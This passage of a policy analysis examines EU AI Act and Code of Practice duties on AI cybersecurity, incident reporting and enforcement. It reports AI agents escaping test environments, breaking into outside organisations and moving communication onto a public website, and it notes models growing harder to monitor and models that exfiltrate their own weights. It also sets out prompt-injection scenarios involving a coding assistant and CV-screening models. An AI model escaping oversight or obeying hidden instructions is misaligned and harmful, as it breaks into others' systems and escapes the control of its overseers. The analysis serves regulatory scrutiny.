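Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of models with systemic risk to track and document serious incidents. They must report relevant information about the incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities.

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Theft of model weights is not on the list. If a spy copies a weights file and nobody has used the copy yet, the laboratory's AI system has not malfunctioned, and it is hard to identify any of the four harms.

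The Code is stricter. Under Measure 9.3, signatories must report a "serious cybersecurity breach", which expressly includes cyberattacks and the exfiltration of weights, whether by an intruder or by the model itself. Signatories probably wouldn't have to report a competitor who copied a model through thousands of queries, because this doesn't fit the glossary's definition of exfiltration.

Under the Code's glossary, the Act's definition prevails for any term that Article 3 of the Act defines, including "serious incident". A signatory could therefore argue that the theft of model weights isn't a serious incident if it causes no further harm. The AI Office would be unlikely to accept this argument, which would leave the Code's deadline for reporting weight theft with almost no effect. But a company that hasn't signed the Code, such as Meta, could make the same argument from the Act alone, and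 with more success.

### The reporting deadlines

The Code's deadlines for an initial report start when the signatory learns that its model was involved in an incident, or reasonably suspects a causal link. Article 73 of the Act similarly requires providers of high-risk systems to report to the authority of the country where the incident happened. The table gives the Article 73 deadlines as adopted in 2024.

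| Incident | Model with systemic risk (Code, Measure 9.3) | High-risk AI system (Article 73) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of weights | 5 days | No separate category |
| Death of a person | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | 15 days |

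Article 73 also sets a two-day limit for reporting widespread infringements, which are broadly breaches of EU law that harm people in several member states. In both texts, the deadlines are the latest a report may be submitted.

The initial report required by the Code covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model involved and the signatory's response. Signatories must update it at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The later reports include a root cause analysis, which covers any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. A signatory may also have to revise its Model Report after a serious incident or near miss.

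Five days is short for a company that has just discovered an intruder, but the initial report can be brief. The larger problem is that the deadline starts only when the company discovers the intrusion. If a state's hackers stay hidden for two years, the company can go that long without telling the AI Office and still not miss the deadline.

For high-risk systems, the missing category matters more. If a thief downloads the vendor's fine-tuned CV-scoring model, Article 73 requires a report only if one of the four harms follows. An applicant who reaches the top of one shortlist with a hidden line probably causes none of them. But if somebody planted instructions that made the assistant reject women, the vendor would have to report it, because equal treatment at work is a fundamental right that EU law protects. Reporting duties in other cybersecurity laws may cover some of what Article 73 leaves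 out.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly and notified the AI Office.

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report this incident but that future incidents may not be reportable. The Act's definition makes this plausible. Suppose an agent broke into a company's server, looked around and left without damaging anything or opening personal data. Under the Code, a signatory would have to report the cyberattack within five days. A provider that hadn't signed could argue that nobody had suffered any of the four harms in the Act's definition.

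OpenAI's reporting suggests that the definition leaves considerable room for interpretation. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported on 18 September that the company had not formally reported an incident involving RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. Independent security researchers had revealed that OpenAI's agents targeted the registry in May and tried to exploit a newly discovered flaw. OpenAI said the agents had done harmless tasks and fetched public information, and that it couldn't confirm the attempted exploit. The company also filed no report after its agents used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be reading the duty rather narrowly.

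That inference is fair but not conclusive, since the two unreported cases may have caused little harm. Under the Code they might be near misses, meaning situations that could have become serious incidents but didn't. Signatories track near misses, but Measure 9.3 sets no deadline for reporting them individually. The company first judges which category an event falls into, and an outsider can challenge that judgement only after hearing of the event.

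GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the EU rules don't require an independent investigation. The public learned of the recent incidents from researchers, government evaluators and the companies' own disclosures. The EU's rules still covered more than California's, because California officials said the Hugging Face incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

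### From the first requests to possible proceedings

The Commission first used its powers in the last week of August 2026, when it asked some developers of the most advanced models about cybersecurity and the protection of their physical infrastructure. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the requests in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. She said the main concern was how developers prevent people or AI from stealing the model, which is close to the wording of Commitment 6. The Commission also asked how much access outside evaluators get, what the companies do with outside safety recommendations and how they monitor models after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

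Virkkunen didn't name the companies and said that some providers had received no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them. A request is the Commission's mildest formal power, but a company that doesn't answer one risks a fine.

In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told providers to "get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. On 9 October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after several cyberattacks by AI systems that were out of control. In Anthropic's case, a model reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient,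 according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

By late November the Commission had asked the two companies for more detail. According to Uuk, it asked about the number of incidents, any effects in the EU and the changes the companies had since made to their security and risk assessment. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. OpenAI reported this problem in its documentation for GPT-6 Astra, as Martino Lena describes. The company released the model anyway and relied mainly on the model's underlying alignment, its trained tendency to behave as intended.

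No fine had followed by 6 December 2026. On that date, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarised a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the replies. Uuk also reports an open letter in which several civil society groups urged EU leaders to back every further step, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. The groups want the EU to be able to verify companies' statements about themselves, such as their evaluation results.

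### Does the Act cover models that stay in-house?

The Act's research exemption is an obstacle to any proceedings over the summer's incidents. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. Both companies' agents escaped during tests, and lawyers told journalists in October that the exemption therefore covers the incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the cases as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment.

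The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a deliberate, temporary trial of a system outside the laboratory to gather data. This exclusion may not apply to OpenAI, because it did not intend such a trial when its models reached Hugging Face.

Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the Act may cover models that a company never releases. She starts from OpenAI's technical report, which found that a research model used only inside the company had the broadest confirmed role in the incident. Companies also use such models to develop their next ones, so whether the Act covers them matters well beyond this incident.

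Recital 97 offers some support for her position. It excludes models used for purely internal processes, but only if those processes are not essential for providing a product or service to others and people's rights are not affected. A model that only sorts a laboratory's internal bug reports would easily meet both conditions. One that writes much of the code for a commercial chatbot may fail the first, and one that breaks into another company's servers and finds personal data there may fail the second. But this is a recital, and it doesn't clearly treat a model that was never on the market as if it had been.

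The Commission could make two other arguments if a company already sells models with systemic risk. First, Article 55(1)(b), which Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy shows unchanged, requires providers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its sale. Second, the Commission's 2025 guidelines treat later versions that a provider develops from one large training run as the same model. If the escaped agent was a variant of a model already on sale, the company could have been responsible for it throughout. A model from a new training run would be harder to include.

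The date of OpenAI's incident is another obstacle. It happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's duties already applied but the Commission did not yet have the power to fine, so OpenAI could object to a penalty for conduct before 2 August. The Commission has a stronger case over the companies' conduct since then, including how fully they answer its questions.

Signatories have less reason to rely on the exemption, because the Code's security commitments start during development and treat a model that exfiltrates its own weights as an insider threat. But the Code is voluntary, and breaking a commitment is not in itself a breach of the Act.

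### The dispute over access to Mythos 5

Supervisors also need access to the models. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, gained access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 three months after selected partners did, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). ENISA had good reason to want earlier access because the model is unusually capable of cyberattacks.

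The AI Act gave ENISA no right of access to the model. Under Article 92, the Commission can demand access, but only to check a provider's compliance or investigate systemic risks, not to look for flaws in European software before attackers find them. If Anthropic supplied even one partner in the EU, the model was probably on the EU market, and the AI Office was entitled to the Model Report. If all the partners were elsewhere, the Commission had little to rely on except Anthropic's commitments under the Code.

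Martino Lena mentions that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading laboratories. These teams could examine a model before release and check whether its weights are as well protected as the company reports. They would also be insiders under the Code's definition, so a laboratory would want to vet them as carefully as its own staff.

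## Should the duties be merged?

Nobody appears to have published a proposal to merge Articles 15 and 55 of the AI Act. The published debate is about narrower questions, such as whether AI law and cybersecurity law use the same concepts, and whether a model's developer should answer for products that other companies build on it. Legislators could merge the duties by writing one article on security for all AI, or by keeping both articles and having one authority enforce them.

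The duties are separate partly because of the order in which the EU drafted its rules. Nolte and colleagues trace the division to the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, which put resilience to attack under "technical robustness and safety" and did not mention cybersecurity. A 2020 Commission White Paper still listed attacks under robustness and accuracy. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act was the first of these documents to make cybersecurity a separate item. The proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, but legislators added one during the negotiations, with its own cybersecurity duty.

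### The case for one duty

A single attack can begin as prompt injection in an application and end as theft of the model's weights. Suppose an engineer at an AI laboratory uses a coding assistant that runs with the engineer's permissions. An outsider posts a bug report containing a hidden instruction. The assistant reads it, finds the folder where the laboratory stores its weights and starts uploading them. If the laboratory assigned prompt injection and weight theft to separate teams with different rulebooks, perhaps nobody would watch the step between them.

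No one seems to have published this argument in the debate on the Act, and there is a good answer to it. Having two duties leaves no gap here, because Article 55(1)(d) requires the laboratory to protect the model from theft by any route, so the laboratory has to restrict the assistant's permissions anyway. Article 15 doesn't apply, because a coding assistant for the laboratory's own staff is not a high-risk system.

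The reverse route is harder to address. Someone who has stolen the laboratory's weights can search them offline for wording that makes the model describe any candidate as outstanding, then hide that wording in CVs sent to a vendor that uses the same model. The vendor has the duty to withstand those CVs, but the laboratory may be the only one that knows an attacker can now prepare them. A signatory of the Code must report the theft to the AI Office, but no provision clearly requires it to warn the vendor. A combined duty could include such a warning, but adding one sentence to Article 55 could do the same and would be a much smaller change.

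Nolte and colleagues come close to treating the two problems as one. They count manipulated inputs, jailbreaks and denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system until it stops responding, as cybersecurity problems alongside weight theft. But the legislators could define cybersecurity once, in Article 3, without merging the duties. In doing so, they could also settle whether Article 15 covers a stolen weights file.

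Another complaint concerns the number of authorities. Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow (2023) wrote in *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation*, a report for ENISA, that the governance of the draft AI Act and that of the Cybersecurity Act should "work in harmony" to avoid duplicated effort at national level. Merging Articles 15 and 55 would do little about this, because a vendor answers to several authorities after a break-in mainly under laws outside the AI Act, and it has no Article 55 duty to merge. The overlap within the AI Act mainly affects laboratories that sell high-risk products based on their own models. Since August 2026, the AI Office has probably supervised most of these laboratories for both the model and the product.

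Bezombes and colleagues also saw a risk that standards bodies would address trustworthiness separately in their AI and cybersecurity work. By trustworthiness they meant qualities such as robustness, human oversight and good data, which overlap with security in practice. For example, a recruiter who checks rankings for ordinary errors may be the first to notice an attack. CEN and CENELEC had already divided the work between JTC 13, for cybersecurity and data protection, and JTC 21, for AI. Three years later, JTC 21's draft standard for Article 15 leaves out server security, which is closer to JTC 13's field.

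The ENISA report suggests a remedy that doesn't require merging the duties. Bezombes and colleagues thought that, because AI is essentially software, general standards such as ISO/IEC 27001, on managing information security, could reduce some of the risks if companies had guidance on applying them to AI. The drafters of prEN 18282 could make ISO/IEC 27001 a binding reference. Small vendors would pay more to comply, and the Commission might object that the draft went beyond Article 15(5), but prEN 18282 would then cover server security too.

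A merger would also not help with the email assistant that obeys a hidden instruction in an incoming message, because neither article covers that product. To cover it, the EU would have to impose cybersecurity duties on ordinary AI products. That is a far bigger decision, and an unlikely one while the EU is trying to reduce the burden on business.

### The case for separate duties

Industry lobbying has favoured separate duties for models and systems. According to *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, a paper in the German parliament's lobby register, the Code should cover only what a provider can do at the model layer, because the high-risk rules already deal with systems. The paper objects to evaluating a model for every existing and future product relevant to a risk. It also recommends limiting monitoring after release, which it says can threaten privacy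 and conflict with the requirements of heavily regulated customers. Providers would instead investigate reports from the companies using their models.

The division does make responsibility clearer, because a laboratory can't see how a vendor filters CVs and the vendor has no control over who enters the laboratory's server room. If one article addressed both companies, each could more easily blame the other after an attack.

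But the paper relies too heavily on the high-risk rules, which cover CV screening but not most other products. It acknowledges that work on models and work on systems must fit together, but doesn't explain who would act when a product is not high-risk. The final Code adopted only part of the paper's position, since signatories must still monitor their models inside their own products. The industry argument is hardest to defend for signatories with their own products, because they hold the model weights and also run the application.

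Weight thieves and people who plant hidden instructions are also very different attackers. The Code expects providers to defend against at least a well-funded professional team from outside, while an applicant can hide a line in a CV using an ordinary word processor. No commentator on the Act seems to have argued for separate duties on this basis, and the argument is not strong. Article 15(5) already covers both lone applicants and organised fraud rings, and a provider can assess each attacker separately under a single duty.

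A better reason to keep the duties separate is that some defences are more mature than others. Companies have been encrypting files and restricting logins for decades, and an auditor can check whether they do it properly. Nobody has a defence that stops every hidden instruction. Bezombes and colleagues noted that some aspects of AI cybersecurity were still being researched and might not be mature enough for exhaustive standards. If the law asked for one overall level of security, a vendor could use its well-secured servers to excuse an assistant that obeys any instruction hidden in white text.

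The contrast has limits, since RAND concluded in 2024 that companies could not yet stop the most capable states from stealing model weights. Drafters could also prevent this kind of offsetting in a single article by listing attacks that providers must address, as Article 15(5) partly does.

Separate documents can also change at different speeds. The Commission can have the Code revised without waiting for CEN and CENELEC, whose cybersecurity standard is more than a year late. The lobby paper warned that detailed security measures could lock in practices that are changing quickly, and proposed that the Code refer to technical standards for the details where feasible.

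The disadvantage of keeping the duties separate is that the documents diverge. For example, the draft standard defines prompt injection and the copying of a model through its answers, but the Code's safety chapter defines neither. A laboratory that sells its own CV assistant has to work with both vocabularies. A shared glossary would help that laboratory and take little effort. Together with a duty to warn customers about stolen weights, it would achieve much of what a merger could.

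### What the EU has done so far

Only one of the EU's three relevant reforms, the 2026 amendment to the AI Act, has become law, and it left both cybersecurity duties unchanged. *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, an analysis of the original proposal by the law firm Kennedys, had described the proposed changes as limited to timing and procedure.

The amendment combines only procedures and supervisors. According to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, conformity assessment bodies can now use a single application and a unified assessment for the AI Act and product-safety law. This may help the maker of a medical device show that its system resists manipulated scans. It does not help the vendor of a CV assistant, which assesses its own product, or affect the protection of a laboratory's model weights. The AI Office's wider powers are relevant to both weight theft and application-layer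 attacks, but only where the same corporate group makes the model and the system.

The second reform is a single EU reporting point for cybersecurity and data incidents, which the Commission proposed in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a separate package from the AI amendment. National governments resisted. In comments collected by the Council of the EU (2026), Germany said it shared a position on the plan with France, Italy and the Netherlands. A Council of the EU working paper suggested instead a public website, run by ENISA, that would explain when, where and how to report under each law. Reports would still go only to member states.

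The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026), the Council wants one entry point in each member state and an information point at EU level. The text also includes steps towards a harmonised framework for notifications, including cross-border ones (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). Talks could not begin then because Parliament had not settled its own position.

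Either version would simplify reporting for a vendor that now has to report one break-in under several laws, though under the Council's version it might still have to report in more than one country. The effect on AI security would be incidental. A theft of model weights would be reported through the new entry points only if another law already made it reportable, for instance because the laboratory counts as a cloud provider under NIS2. An attack using a hidden instruction might qualify if it caused a leak of personal data. The plan does not appear to cover reports of serious incidents under the AI Act.

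The third reform, the revision of the Cybersecurity Act, is also unfinished. In January 2026, the Commission proposed giving itself the power to designate foreign countries as sources of digital risk, so that authorities could exclude their suppliers from essential infrastructure. Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026), citing Politico, reports that member states dropped this mechanism in late November for fear of Chinese trade retaliation. According to TechCentral.ie's *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China* (2026), regulators will now assess individual companies and keep the power to ban equipment they consider dangerous.

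This dispute is about supply chains in telecommunications, energy and transport, and above all about Huawei's hardware. It doesn't directly concern model weights or attacks on AI applications. The revision could still affect Article 15 by changing which certificates the AI Act accepts or the definition of cybersecurity they rely on. A definition that matched the AI Act's would remove one source of confusion without merging any duties.

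### Criticism of the 2026 reform

Critics of the amendment to the AI Act have said little about cybersecurity, but some of their objections apply to it. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), Vera Lúcia Raposo calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU mostly gained time. Raposo welcomes the new ban on AI systems that generate intimate images without consent, because it closes a specific gap. But the postponed deadlines leave the law's design unchanged. Standards are unfinished, qualified assessment bodies are scarce, and it is still unclear how the AI Office, the AI Board and the national authorities will work together.

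The standard prEN 18282 may still be unfinished when the new deadline arrives, leaving vendors that couldn't comply for lack of a standard still waiting for one. Delaying Article 15 was still better than keeping the original date. The duty would have applied from August 2026, less than three weeks after the public enquiry on the draft closed, and every vendor would have had to guess what counted as adequate protection against a hidden instruction.

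Raposo also doubts that one standard can work across sectors as different as healthcare, law enforcement and education. That counts against a merger, because a combined duty would also have to cover the most advanced general-purpose models. But Raposo's point that complicated rules help companies that can afford lawyers favours a merger. A small vendor, for example, may have to consult four or five laws after one stolen password.

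In a joint analysis presented in AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus*, civil society groups argue that the reform "should not have happened" because important safeguards had not yet begun to apply. They would have preferred the Commission to support the existing law with guidance, enforcement and timely standards. Stan (2026) reports in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* that industry, by contrast, finds the simplification drive too slow. The groups and Raposo disagree about how much regulation is desirable, but both regard the missing standards as a central problem.

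An academic commentary published by Jean Monnet Saar criticises the method behind the amendment. The Commission collected specific complaints from stakeholders in workshops and answered them with very technical changes to a law that did not yet fully apply. This method is unlikely to lead to a common approach to AI security, which would require examining the laws together. According to the Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's digital and AI omnibus*, the Commission has planned such a review, a "digital fitness check" on the cumulative effect of the EU's digital rules, which is due for adoption in the first quarter of 2027.
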